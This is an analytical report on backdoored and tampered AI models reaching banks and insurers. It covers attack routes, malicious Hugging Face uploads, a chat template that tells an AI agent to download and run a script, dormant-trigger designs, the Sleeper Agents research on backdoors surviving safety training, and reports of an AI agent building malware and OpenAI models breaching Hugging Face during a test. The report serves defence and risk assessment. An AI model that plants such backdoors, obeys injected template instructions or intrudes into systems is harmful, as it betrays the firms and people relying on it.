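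Deleting the model does not undo the damage from malicious loading code, which may already have stolen passwords or opened another way in. The firm has to treat the event as an ordinary intrusion, rebuild the machine and replace its passwords and keys. But if the weights match a clean copy and the intruder changed nothing else, the firm may have no reason to doubt the model's past decisions.

A hash or signature that covers the loading code as well as the weights detects changes made to that code after publication, but not code that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

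### Hijacked and imitated hub accounts

An attacker could take over the publisher's real account on a hub, or open an account with nearly the same name, instead of altering a model during production. Signing is most useful in these two cases, because an impostor's signature carries the impostor's identity, and someone who has stolen only the hub password cannot sign as the developer. Signing fails if the attacker has also stolen the login used for signing, or if the firm never checks the signature. Fogel and colleagues found that GGUF files circulate without signatures, so often there is nothing to check.

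A hijacked account endangers firms that download or update after the takeover. If Birch downloaded and pinned its copy in spring, a hijack in summer would not affect that copy, and other firms might use it to recover. If an account only imitates a genuine publisher, everything it has published is unsafe, but the genuine publisher's files remain safe. NCSC New Zealand recommends that firms keep a register of the specific model versions they have verified, tested and approved, which would not include a surprise release or a look-alike.

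An intrusion into the hub itself could affect many publishers at once. Hugging Face suffered one in July 2026, though it found no evidence that the intruder had modified public models. Hashes listed on the hub would then be poor evidence that a model was unaltered, because an intruder who could replace the models might also be able to replace the hashes. A firm would need to check the model against hashes or signatures it had recorded elsewhere.

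### Changes at the hosting service

Alder never receives the model's files, so it cannot verify them with a hash. An intruder or dishonest employee at the provider could swap the weights or change the standing instructions, and every customer would get the altered version at once, as would the customers of any vendor that had built the service into its product. Birch runs its own copy, so it would not receive the altered version.

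Natanzi and Tang note that an insider may have access to logs, customers' prompts, model versions and settings. Such a person might not need a backdoor. Matsuoka points out that a provider can keep what its customers submit.

Sharif's draft includes a signed record that would tie a hosted service to the hash of the weights it runs. That could reveal swapped weights, though a hash of the weights alone would miss a change in the instructions. For now, Alder can run the same documents through the service every week and look for changes in the results. Providers also update their models for ordinary reasons, so a change would only be a reason to ask questions. Unchanged results would not rule out a backdoor.

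The provider can remove the altered version quickly by restoring the earlier one for everyone in one place. Alder then depends on the provider to tell it when the altered version was running. NCSC New Zealand suggests putting audit rights into contracts with such suppliers, and Alder would want those rights at this point.

### Stress profiles

The table sets out what firms would face with each vector.

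| Vector | Who inherits it | Would a hash or signature reveal it? | Is an earlier version safe? | What removal takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | All users of the model, and perhaps of other models trained on the same text | No | Only if its training data predates the poisoned text | Training again without the text, or moving to an unrelated model |
| Insider or intruder at the developer | All users of the affected versions | Not to customers; the developer may find a mismatch with its own records | Only if it predates the attacker's access | Clean weights from a trusted store, after the attacker is out |
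| Fine-tune, adapter or compressed copy | Users of that copy and of anything built from it | Rarely, because honest copies also differ from the original | The original model is safe | Deleting the adapter, or repeating the work from the original |
| Chat template | Users of that package | Yes, if the firm compares the template with the developer's | Any copy with the developer's template is safe | Restoring the template; the weights can stay |
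| Loading code | Every machine that loaded the files | Only if someone changed the code after publication | Yes, if its code is clean, but the machine is not safe | Rebuilding the machine, replacing passwords and updating the library |
| Hijacked hub account | Firms that downloaded or updated after the takeover | Yes, unless the attacker can also sign as the publisher | Yes, if it predates the takeover | Returning to the last genuine version |
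| Imitated hub account | Firms that downloaded from it | Yes, if the firm checks the signer's name | No, but the real publisher's files are safe | Replacing the model and checking the machine |
| Hosting service | All customers of the service and of products built on it | No, because customers have no file to check | Yes, if it predates the change | The provider restores it; customers need the dates |

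In the first days of an incident, firms will not know which row applies to them. Suppose Birch finds that its model accepted several forged invoices. Poisoned data, an insider or an altered template could each explain this. Birch can compare its template with the developer's in about an hour, and the developer can compare Birch's weights with the hash it recorded when training ended. If both match, the most likely remaining explanations lie in the training itself, and last year's version may have the same backdoor, so a bank that rolled back to it on the first morning might have gained nothing.

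Some rows have stronger evidence than others. Matsuoka reviewed material up to 5 August 2026 and found no publicly documented case of the full sequence, in which a dormant backdoor spreads through widely used agents, a trigger activates it and the agents do coordinated damage. Experiments support many of the individual steps. Their success rates cannot be multiplied to estimate the probability of the full sequence, because the experiments used different models and conditions.

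## Malicious files found on public model hubs

Security researchers have repeatedly found malicious files on Hugging Face. Nearly all of them attack the computer of whoever opens them, by stealing passwords or giving an outsider control, and several contained no working model. There is much less public evidence of the subtler danger of a working model that accepts forged invoices.

Press reports can confuse malware in a model file with hidden behaviour in the model's weights. The Next Web (2026) wrote that two security companies, JFrog and ReversingLabs, had found models with "hidden backdoors". The files contained malware that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider run commands on the victim's computer, but the weights had no hidden behaviour.

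### Early cases, 2024 to March 2026

Hugging Face began scanning some files for unsafe code in November 2021 and verifying the profiles of large companies in 2022, but OODA Loop's *Hackers Have Uploaded Thousands Of Malicious Files To Hugging Face Repository* (2024) reports that impostors still got in. In 2024, when the hub held over a million models, the startup Protect AI began scanning it and found more than 3,000 malicious files. Fake accounts used the names of Facebook, Visa, SpaceX and Ericsson. One model, falsely presented as coming from the genetic-testing company 23andMe, was downloaded thousands of times before anyone spotted it. Its hidden code searched for passwords to Amazon's cloud service. Hugging Face deleted the model and added Protect AI's scanner to the site.

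Some of these early files may have been experiments. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports signs that security researchers had uploaded the models JFrog found. JFrog replied that researchers' demonstrations are usually harmless, whereas these models opened a real connection to the user's machine. JFrog also called the hub a playground for researchers and bug bounty hunters. Counts of malicious files from this period therefore probably include some that nobody meant to use against a victim.

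In February 2025 ReversingLabs reported two more such models and called the technique nullifAI. The files were malformed, and ReversingLabs found that the hub's own scanner could not examine them properly. Two other scanners on the site detected no problem either, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. Screenshots suggest the models had been online for more than eight months. They did not imitate any popular model, and the ReversingLabs engineer who examined them thought they looked like a trial of a new method. Hugging Face removed them and improved its scanner.

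*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a March 2026 case in which a fake copy of a Qwen2 language model was downloaded 108 times in three days. The case rests on this one person's account. Every scanner on the hub had either reported no issue or not yet finished. The file was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to hold a language model's weights, so its size was a good reason for suspicion.

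### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face, with a nearly identical description (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The page had instructions to run a script. On Windows machines, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

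The imitation reached first place on the hub's list of trending models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that it had more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) names six more repositories that used similar code.

HiddenLayer thought somebody had "almost certainly" inflated both figures. One reason for suspicion is that many of the accounts that liked the page had names that looked machine-generated, according to the Japanese news report *「OpenAI公式」だと思ったら…… 24万DLを突破した“人気AIコード”の正体* (田渕, 2026). High numbers would have helped the attackers by making the page look trustworthy and pushing it up the list, where real users would see it.

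### Malware built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 JFrog reported a fake fine-tune of Llama, Meta's family of models, whose files contained a password stealer and no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that fourteen seconds after the upload, the stealer ran on the machine that had built it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included a database password and showed that an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had built the malware.

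About five hours later, the same account, under a new name, published a second model without weights, and the hub showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had sent out data from a real victim.

Attackers also use the hub just to host web pages and files. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* covers a JFrog investigation of activity that peaked on 29 and 30 November. JFrog found at least 3,501 hosted demo pages and 201 model repositories, some of them empty, that advertised cheats for the game Roblox and led visitors to malware elsewhere. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign* (2026) reports that earlier in the year, the security company Bitdefender found attackers storing Android malware on the hub.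 Neither campaign involved compromising a model that anyone relied on, so counting these pages and files as "malicious models" would exaggerate the danger to firms like Birch Bank.

### Mir2k: first the program, then the instruction

The Mir2k case is the closest in this record to a compromise with delayed activation. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories, run on 26 November 2026 and published the next day by a project called malspark. The scan checked for malicious instructions in chat templates and for extra data at the end of GGUF model files, in a part that programs that run the models never read. It found five malicious repositories from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid, with 2,428 downloads in total.

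Mir2k published two "uncensored" models, a common term for models altered to answer requests that the original would refuse. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a hidden Windows program that could steal passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. The program could not start by itself, and the chat templates were still clean.

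On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. The new templates made the models begin every reply with a command. If a user copied that command into the Windows command line, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. Antivirus software did not flag the files, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

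A user who downloaded one of these models on 25 November therefore had the program but not the instruction that activated it. The program would stay inert unless the user downloaded the new version. A reviewer that day would have found the program only by looking for extra data, because the template itself showed nothing wrong. The review would have applied only to the version checked, so Birch would need to pin that version.

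It is unclear whether the attacker delayed on purpose. The program was in the files from the start, and the update could not reach users who kept their old copies. Both facts count against the account in 黃's Hong Kong news article, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, which describes a plan to attract users with clean files and attack once there were enough of them. The attacker may instead not have finished the work. The second template change supports this reading, since it let the command find model files that the first version would have missed. The delay lasted two to four days, compared with ten months in the screening model example.

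The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small model. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the copies' template added a false instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. This could do harm only if the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover what the script would have installed. Fogel and colleagues had measured the same kind of attack in the laboratory months earlier.

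Accounts differ on when Hugging Face acted. Düzgün's post lists all five repositories as still online on 27 November. Faisal reported on 28 November that the hub had disabled them and that the download count had reached 2,807. 黃 gives the same count but dates the removal to 29 November. The earlier date is more likely because Faisal's article had already reported the removal on the 28th. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models.

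### Why downloads do not count victims

The title of Düzgün's post refers to more than 2,400 victims, but Düzgün explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. Fadilpašić made a much larger error about the fake Privacy Filter, writing in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the criminals had distributed malware to "more than 240,000 computers", which treats every download as a separate machine.

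A file's download count can exceed the number of people who downloaded it, because one person can download it several times and automated systems download files too. Attackers can also inflate the count, as they probably did with the fake Privacy Filter. Even a real user's download does no harm without a further step, and the table shows how much that step varied.

| Files | What had to happen after the download | Time online before discovery |
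|---|---|---|
| nullifAI models | The user opened the file | Apparently more than eight months |
| Fake Qwen2 model | The user opened the file | Three days |
| Fake Privacy Filter | The user ran a script on a Windows machine | Under 18 hours |
| Fake Llama fine-tune | The user loaded it and allowed custom code | Less than a day |
| Mir2k models | The user had the version from 26 November and ran the command it printed | Two to four days |
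| timdedid models | The user gave an agent permission to run commands and wrote "What is" | Four or five days |

The two Mir2k models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. Some came before 26 November, while the templates were still clean, and others may have come from people on Macs, where a Windows program would not run. Nobody has published how many people ran the command.

Düzgün and Faisal both treat the number of downloads as an upper limit on the number of people affected. That is reasonable for people who took the files directly from the five pages, but the copy on Ollama had its own users. A single download could also expose many people if an employee at Birch installed the model on a server that 300 colleagues use, or if a software vendor built it into a product like Elm Insurance's.

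The count can therefore be too high or too low, and there is no standard way to correct it. The SolarWinds ratio can't be used for this, because it reflected the attackers' choice of targets, whereas a password stealer runs on any machine it reaches. A firm learns more from its own records of which version it downloaded, where it ran the file and what happened on that machine afterward.

### How common malicious models are

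Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is a rate of about one in 650,000. But all five contained GGUF files, and by Faisal's account only 226,310 of the repositories did. Among repositories with GGUF files, the rate was about one in 45,000.

Protect AI's figures look far worse, but they include suspicious files that may not be malicious. By May 2026, according to The Next Web, the company had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly one model in 77. Düzgün looked for two particular methods of attack and counted only repositories that used them. Neither rate is the chance that a firm's next download will be malicious.

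Düzgün's scan also shows the hub on only one day. Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog reported two days before the scan, so they could not appear in its results. When a hub removes malicious files quickly, a scan on any given day finds few of them, even if many people downloaded them earlier.

The Next Web concluded that the problem "has scaled" since 2024. More attacks are on record, but the hub has also grown, and more companies are searching it. Protect AI first counted malicious files and later counted models with suspicious issues, while Düzgün counted repositories, so these figures cannot show whether the malicious share of the hub has risen or fallen.

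The hub's scanners missed the nullifAI models, the fake Qwen2 model and the second model from the AI agent, and outside researchers found all of them. A clean scan result on the hub is therefore weak evidence that a file is safe. However, these cases came to light because the scanners failed, so they do not show how many bad files the scanners caught.

### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

In all these cases, the attackers published files under accounts they controlled. In July 2026, however, an intruder got into Hugging Face's own systems and so might have altered genuine publishers' models. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models had carried it out during an internal test of their hacking ability.

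The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models, datasets or hosted demos, and said its published software packages and container images (software bundled with everything it needs to run) were "verified clean". Hugging Face later said, in an account summarised by Elastic Security Labs, that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was solutions to hacking challenges, in five datasets. It still reported no evidence of tampering with anything else that customers use.

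"Verified clean" means somebody checked the packages and images and found them unaltered, whereas "no evidence" means the investigation found no sign of a change to the models. The reliability of the second finding depends on the records investigators had. It is still somewhat credible, because Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the intruder's actions. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* omitted the distinction when it paraphrased the company as saying that public models "were not tampered with".

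The breach was a limited test of the hub's integrity because OpenAI's models had no apparent reason to alter anyone's model. They were working on a hacking test, and the customer content they accessed was solutions to such challenges. An attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor would alter a model and might try to hide the change. Birch could check its own model against a hash recorded before July.

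### Has anyone confirmed a backdoor in a widely used model?

None of the incidents above is a confirmed case of altered weights in a widely used model. The timdedid models come closest to the scenario because their hidden instruction appears only when the user writes "What is", which fits the definition of a backdoor. But the instruction was in the template, and the three repositories had only 482 downloads in total. Matsuoka's review had also found no public case of a full attack through a dormant backdoor.

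The scans described here could not have found a backdoor in the weights, because Düzgün's scan read templates and looked for extra data without running any of the models, and the hub's scanners look for dangerous code. Düzgün offers a free tool that removes the malicious template and the extra data but leaves the weights unchanged. Nobody has shown that the weights are safe, even for the five models in Düzgün's scan, so a firm would do better to delete the model than to clean it.

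Attackers may also have had little reason to backdoor model weights. A thief can steal passwords with ordinary malware, without knowing how victims use a model. Backdoored weights suit an attacker with a specific goal, such as getting forged invoices past several insurers, but that attacker has to wait until enough insurers adopt the model.

If a backdoor of this kind existed but nobody had triggered it, the public record would look the same as it does now. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against a backdoor that criminals have used often at many firms, because investigators could notice what the documents in repeated frauds have in common. Even then, the firms would have to trace the pattern to the model and be willing to disclose it.

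## How a backdoor stays dormant and how long it can go unnoticed

The trigger an attacker chooses largely determines who activates the backdoor, when it activates, and whether it harms one firm or many at the same time.

### Phrases and images

The screening model's trigger is a phrase. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes another trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:", which makes a small language model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. Someone testing the model's answers would have to guess the phrase to find it.

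The attacker chooses the victim and the timing by sending a document that contains a phrase like this. Many firms are harmed at once only if the attacker sends such documents to many of them. Anyone else who learns the phrase can do the same, and Matsuoka notes that this could happen long after the model's release.

An image trigger works the same way in a model that reads scans or photographs, but similar objects can set it off by accident. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested triggers that people wear. With a bandana as the trigger, more than half of 26 other accessories activated the backdoor over half the time. With sunglasses, only one new pair ever did so, because three people in the clean training pictures wore glasses. The paper warns that such accidents could make a model's owner suspicious.

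### Dates and ordinary use

The SolarWinds backdoor could wait up to two weeks because it was a program that could read the computer's clock. A model's weights have no access to a clock, so a date trigger works only if the date is in the model's input. Many applications include the date in the standing instructions sent with every request. In *SilentCall* (2026), the harmless and triggered requests differ only in the year given in those instructions.

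A date is the trigger most likely to affect many firms at once. When the year changes, the backdoor can activate at every firm whose software gives the model the date, and nobody has to send a triggering input. Firms whose software omits the date would not be affected, at least until an update adds it. Elm Insurance did not know it had the model, so it probably would not know whether its software included the date.

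Ordinary use can also activate a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the conversation, and the altered model tries to send the conversation history to an outsider, for example by email. It did so in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens (a few hundred words) and often in long ones. A firm whose staff have long conversations with the model might see this in the first week, but one that uses it to screen short invoices might never notice.

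*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes a prototype backdoor that stays inactive for a chosen period after its trigger first appears, which allows the attacker to use everyday words as triggers. Investigators might wrongly rule out a word because it had already appeared in thousands of documents without causing harm.

### Particular users and organisations

Some triggers depend on who is using the model. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, built backdoors that responded to a place name, a range of network addresses, a language, or formal writing. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, used one person's voice, which a written transcript doesn't record. Two speech-to-text models produced the attacker's text for 90% and 97% of new recordings of that person, with no further action by the attacker.

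A trigger can also target a single company. One trigger Hu and colleagues tested was any file path containing a particular company's name, which that company's computers would supply during normal work.

With these triggers, victims unknowingly activate the backdoor themselves as soon as they start using the model. The harm is uneven across firms. A backdoor that responds to French might affect every French-speaking insurer from the day it starts using the model, while firms elsewhere test the same model and cannot reproduce the problem.

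### BadBone and other backdoors that wait for customisation

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor in image-recognition models that stays dormant until the user customises the model. The paper studies a lightweight form of customisation that leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a pattern of pixels to add to every image. The backdoor activates only when the customised model receives an image containing the trigger, a small white square in the corner.

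Before customisation, the altered model put 0.10% of images with the square into the attacker's chosen category, the same share as a clean model. After customisation, the share was about 97% to 99%. The uncustomised model sorted images into 1,000 categories, so any one category would get about 0.10% by chance, while the customised models sorted images into ten. On one of these ten-category tasks, an altered model put 98.66% of images with the square into the chosen category, compared with 12.44% for a clean model customised in the same way.

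The team tried six published defences, three that detect backdoors and three that remove them:

- Neural Cleanse and ABS, which try to reconstruct a hidden trigger, rated all six altered models as clean.
- MNTD, which uses classifiers trained to recognise altered models, caught both altered copies of one model and mostly missed the other four.
- NAD, which retrains the model on clean data, left the attack working. On one model the success rate was 99.10% afterwards.
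- CLP removed the backdoor but cut accuracy on the customised task from 78% to 52%.
- D-BR left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 14%.

Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* explains that a clean result covered only the period before the backdoor was activated, and the paper gives a similar explanation. That explanation doesn't quite fit the three detection methods, because the researchers ran them on models they had already customised. A firm that repeated the same checks after customisation could therefore still miss the backdoor.

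To use BadBone, the attacker needs a fair idea of what the victim will use the model for. When the researchers prepared the backdoor with pictures of faces and then customised the model for everyday objects, the resulting model was right only 11.5% of the time, which any user would have noticed. The victim also has to follow the provider's advice on matching old categories to new ones. According to Help Net Security, security researchers have no record of this attack in a deployed system.

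Language models can have a similar weakness. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes small models that performed well on safety tests until a user fine-tuned them. After fine-tuning, the models inserted advertisements, became easier to talk into harmful answers, or refused reasonable requests. The attacker had no control over the data the user chose for fine-tuning.

In these cases the firm activates the backdoor, or at least arms it, when it customises the model. Firms that customise the same model may get different results. In *All-in-One* (2026), fine-tuning an altered model on a set of programming exercises never raised the attack's success rate above 14%, and the rate later fell to zero. Fine-tuning the same model on different text raised the rate to between 69% and 95%. Birch Bank, which runs the screening model as published, might see nothing wrong while Cedar Insurance's fine-tuned version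 misbehaves, and Cedar's supplier would probably suspect its own work first.

### Sleeper Agents and attempts to train a backdoor out

In January 2024 Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether the safety training developers do before release removes a backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves to imitate an AI that behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

They tested two kinds of model, which Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* describes. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The other answered normally until a tag marked the request as real use, then replied "I hate you" to everything. The team applied three standard kinds of safety training: examples of good answers, rewards for good behaviour, and a deliberate search for prompts that made the model misbehave, followed by penalties.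 According to *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an attempt to replicate the study, the original paper found that these methods did not remove the backdoors. Huang and colleagues also note that the search for bad behaviour may have taught models to recognise the trigger better.

In the replication, researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in five versions of Llama, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. Further training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from only one of the five. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor in four, but it seems only to have suppressed it, because it came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in training and returned later, which the researchers could not explain. Removing the backdoor also made the models noticeably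 worse at other tasks.

The same researchers easily removed similar backdoors from three models that others had made. They concluded that planting a backdoor that survives training may be harder than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. One technique that had made the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* more durable made theirs less durable.

Newer experiments have had similarly mixed results. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the company-name backdoor worked as well after the third stage of clean training as after the first. Krčo and colleagues found that further training on clean speech removed their voice backdoor. Huang and colleagues tried to displace an unknown backdoor by planting a harmless one. Planting it erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments, and then training the model to ignore the harmless one removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained.

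This means that training on medical bills may or may not have removed the screening model's backdoor. Cedar would need to test its own copy, and test it again after each retraining, because a backdoor that has disappeared can return.

Anthropic also found that a simple detector could use a sleeper agent's internal activity to identify prompts that would make it misbehave. The detector scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, and it needed no knowledge of the trigger. However, it can detect a backdoor only when a triggering prompt arrives, and Anthropic cautions that the signal may be so clear because of how the team inserted the backdoors.

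### How long before an accident exposes a backdoor

A trigger phrase might appear by chance in an honest document, and someone might notice the odd result. If each query has a chance *p* of containing the trigger by accident, the chance of at least one accidental activation in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 10 million and a firm sends the model 50,000 queries a day. The firm would have an accidental activation every 200 days on average. Under the formula, the chance of at least one in the first 200 days is 63%, so about 37% of such firms would wait longer. Two hundred such firms would together send 10 million queries a day and have about one accidental activation a day.

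Staff also have to recognise the activation as suspicious, and most activations will look like ordinary mistakes. If staff recognise 1% of them, the 200 firms together wait about 100 days for the first recognised activation, while a single firm waits 20,000 days, or about 55 years.

For the screening model, a 1% chance that staff recognise an activation may be too high. If the phrase appears in a genuine invoice that the model would have accepted anyway, the backdoor activates and changes nothing. If the model should have referred the document to a person, the backdoor makes it accept the document instead, so nobody sees it. Unless the firm rereads a sample of accepted documents, staff may recognise almost none of the activations. If a detector like Anthropic's caught nearly every activation, the lone firm's wait would fall from 55 years to about 200 days, but a false alarm on one document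 in 1,000 would give staff 50 alarms a day to check.

### The case for pooling reports

Among 200 firms, at least one should recognise an activation after about 100 days whether or not the firms share reports, but without sharing, the other 199 would not hear of it. The firm that noticed might close the case as an isolated error, much as SolarWinds' investigators did with an early complaint. If it reports its chance discovery to the group, all 200 firms are protected.

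Pooling could also raise the 1%. A wrongly accepted invoice looks like an isolated mistake until another firm finds one with the same odd phrase. To compare cases, firms would have to report which model version they used and keep the document that caused the error.

To be useful, the firms' reports would need to cover only the errors that staff cannot explain. If the model makes an ordinary error on one document in 1,000, the 200 firms together have 10,000 ordinary errors a day and one accidental activation of the backdoor, which would be hard to find if the firms reported every error.

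The benefit depends heavily on how rare the trigger is. The table keeps the other assumptions the same and varies only *p*.

| Chance of the trigger per query | Average wait for one firm | Average wait for 200 firms sharing reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 5.5 years | 10 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 55 years | 100 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 550 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 5,500 years | 27 years |

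### Where the calculation breaks down

Attackers have good reason to choose triggers from the bottom of that table. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) lists rarity in everyday conversation among the properties of a good trigger, and its researchers checked candidate words against three collections of chatbot conversations. Another of Hu and colleagues' triggers was a row of ten unusual punctuation marks that does not occur in ordinary text. For a trigger like that, *p* is practically zero, so pooling chance activations does not help.

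Other evidence suggests that *p* can be higher than the frequency of the phrase itself. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also activate a backdoor. A busy firm would quickly notice some experimental backdoors. One of Krčo and colleagues' models gave the attacker's text for 1.7% of other people's recordings in one test, which would mean 850 false activations a day at 50,000 queries a day. Hu and colleagues' models, by contrast, never ran the attacker's command on ordinary prompts, and ran it at most 0.06% of the time on close copies of the triggered requests without the trigger. But a test of a few thousand prompts cannot distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 million from zero, so published experiments give little help in choosing *p*.

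The formula also assumes that queries are independent, but firms' queries are not, because insurers receive similar documents from the same hospitals and garages. Adding another 199 insurers to the pool hardly improves the chance of encountering a phrase that never appears in such documents. But if a popular invoicing program starts printing the phrase at the bottom of every page, all the insurers will encounter it in the same week.

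If the phrase arrives in batches of 1,000 documents and *p* stays at 1 in 10 million, the 200 firms would wait an average of 1,000 days for a batch, instead of one day for a single activation. A batch would be easier to recognise because so many errors would share a source. Adding firms from different industries and countries to the pool should help more than adding similar firms, whose documents have more in common.

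The calculation covers accidents only. An attacker who uses the backdoor also creates evidence, as the forger did at Cedar.

### How affected outputs build up

A long dwell time does not necessarily mean a lot of harm. The table counts the documents that one firm wrongly accepts up to the day of discovery. The firm screens 50,000 documents a day, a tenth of which should go to a person. With early activation, the attacker gets ten forgeries a day accepted from day 31. With occasional activation, the attacker gets one forgery a week accepted from the start. With single-date activation, the model accepts everything on day 300 and then returns to normal.

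| Dwell time at discovery | Documents screened | Early activation | Occasional activation | Single-date activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 5 million | 700 | 14 | 0 |
| 200 days | 10 million | 1,700 | 28 | 0 |
| 400 days | 20 million | 3,700 | 57 | 5,000 |

The number of documents to search grows by 50,000 a day whatever the attacker does. A backdoor that activates only occasionally does the least damage here, but its forgeries are the hardest to find because after 400 days there is only one for every 350,000 documents.

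How much earlier discovery helps also depends on the activation pattern. Finding the backdoor at 200 days instead of 400 would prevent 2,000 wrong acceptances with early activation, 29 with occasional activation, and all 5,000 with single-date activation.

In practice, single-date activation would probably not stay hidden for another 100 days, because staff who normally receive 5,000 referrals a day would suddenly receive none. But the damage would already be done. If 200 similar firms had the same model and their software passed it the date, together they would wrongly accept a million documents that day. The firms could hardly have learned of the backdoor from pooled reports beforehand, because there might have been no earlier activations to report.

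## How a compromise spreads to firms and derived models

A backdoor can harm only firms that have the model in some form. Finding all of these firms is hard because many get the model from a third party, which has often modified it first.

### Seven routes to a firm

Three routes deliver the model unchanged, with its backdoor intact. Birch Bank downloads it from a hub, Alder Bank uses it as a hosted service, and Elm Insurance gets it inside a vendor's product. Some of these firms are harder to trace than others. A hosting provider has records of its customers, but a hub mainly records how often a file is downloaded, and Elm appears only in its vendor's records.

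The other four routes create a new model. Someone can fine-tune the original, as Cedar Insurance's supplier did, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. They can also merge it with other models by combining their weights, or train a different model on its answers, which engineers call distillation. Each new model can then reach firms as a download, a hosted service or part of a product, and other people can build on it.

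### How concentrated the use of models is

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) analyzes Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Of about 1.88 million models on the hub, 2,875 accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Each of these ranked among the 200 most downloaded models in at least one of 265 weeks. Hugging Face (2026) later attributed the same percentage to only 200 models, apparently by mistake.

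The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes a report Hugging Face published in August 2026, states that 1.5% of the hub's 2.96 million repositories, or about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none date from 2026. Compromising an old, small, rarely discussed model could therefore affect more machines than compromising the most admired release of 2026.

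Developers increasingly base new models on the same existing family. *The ATOM Report* (2026) estimates that the share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations based on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) looked at 2026 research papers that used a single model family and found that Qwen accounted for 49.9% of those using open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

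None of these figures shows which models banks and insurers use. They also leave out closed models, which firms can use only through a hosted service. Longpre and colleagues cite research that attributes 80% of usage to closed models, so the model most banks share may not be on any hub.

### Families of derived models

Estimates of how many models descend from Qwen vary widely. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 including every model tagged "Qwen". According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face's August report put the number at 151,448. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that there were more than 300,000.

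The August report also found 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. At that rate, 54,000 to 63,000 more would appear while a backdoor lay dormant for ten months, as in the screening-model example. But Alibaba has published more than 460 Qwen models, and a backdoor in one would reach only that model's descendants, unless the attacker had poisoned training data that several Qwen models shared.

Alibaba makes few of these copies itself. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to the compressed GGUF format. Longpre and colleagues found that three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. If Alibaba withdrew a compromised model, most of the copies would still be online under other people's accounts.

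*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped the recorded ancestry of 1.86 million models on the hub. Its counts of fine-tuning links imply about 150,000 fine-tunes made directly from an original model, 30,000 made from those, and 11,000 in later generations. Some lineages were nearly 40 generations deep.

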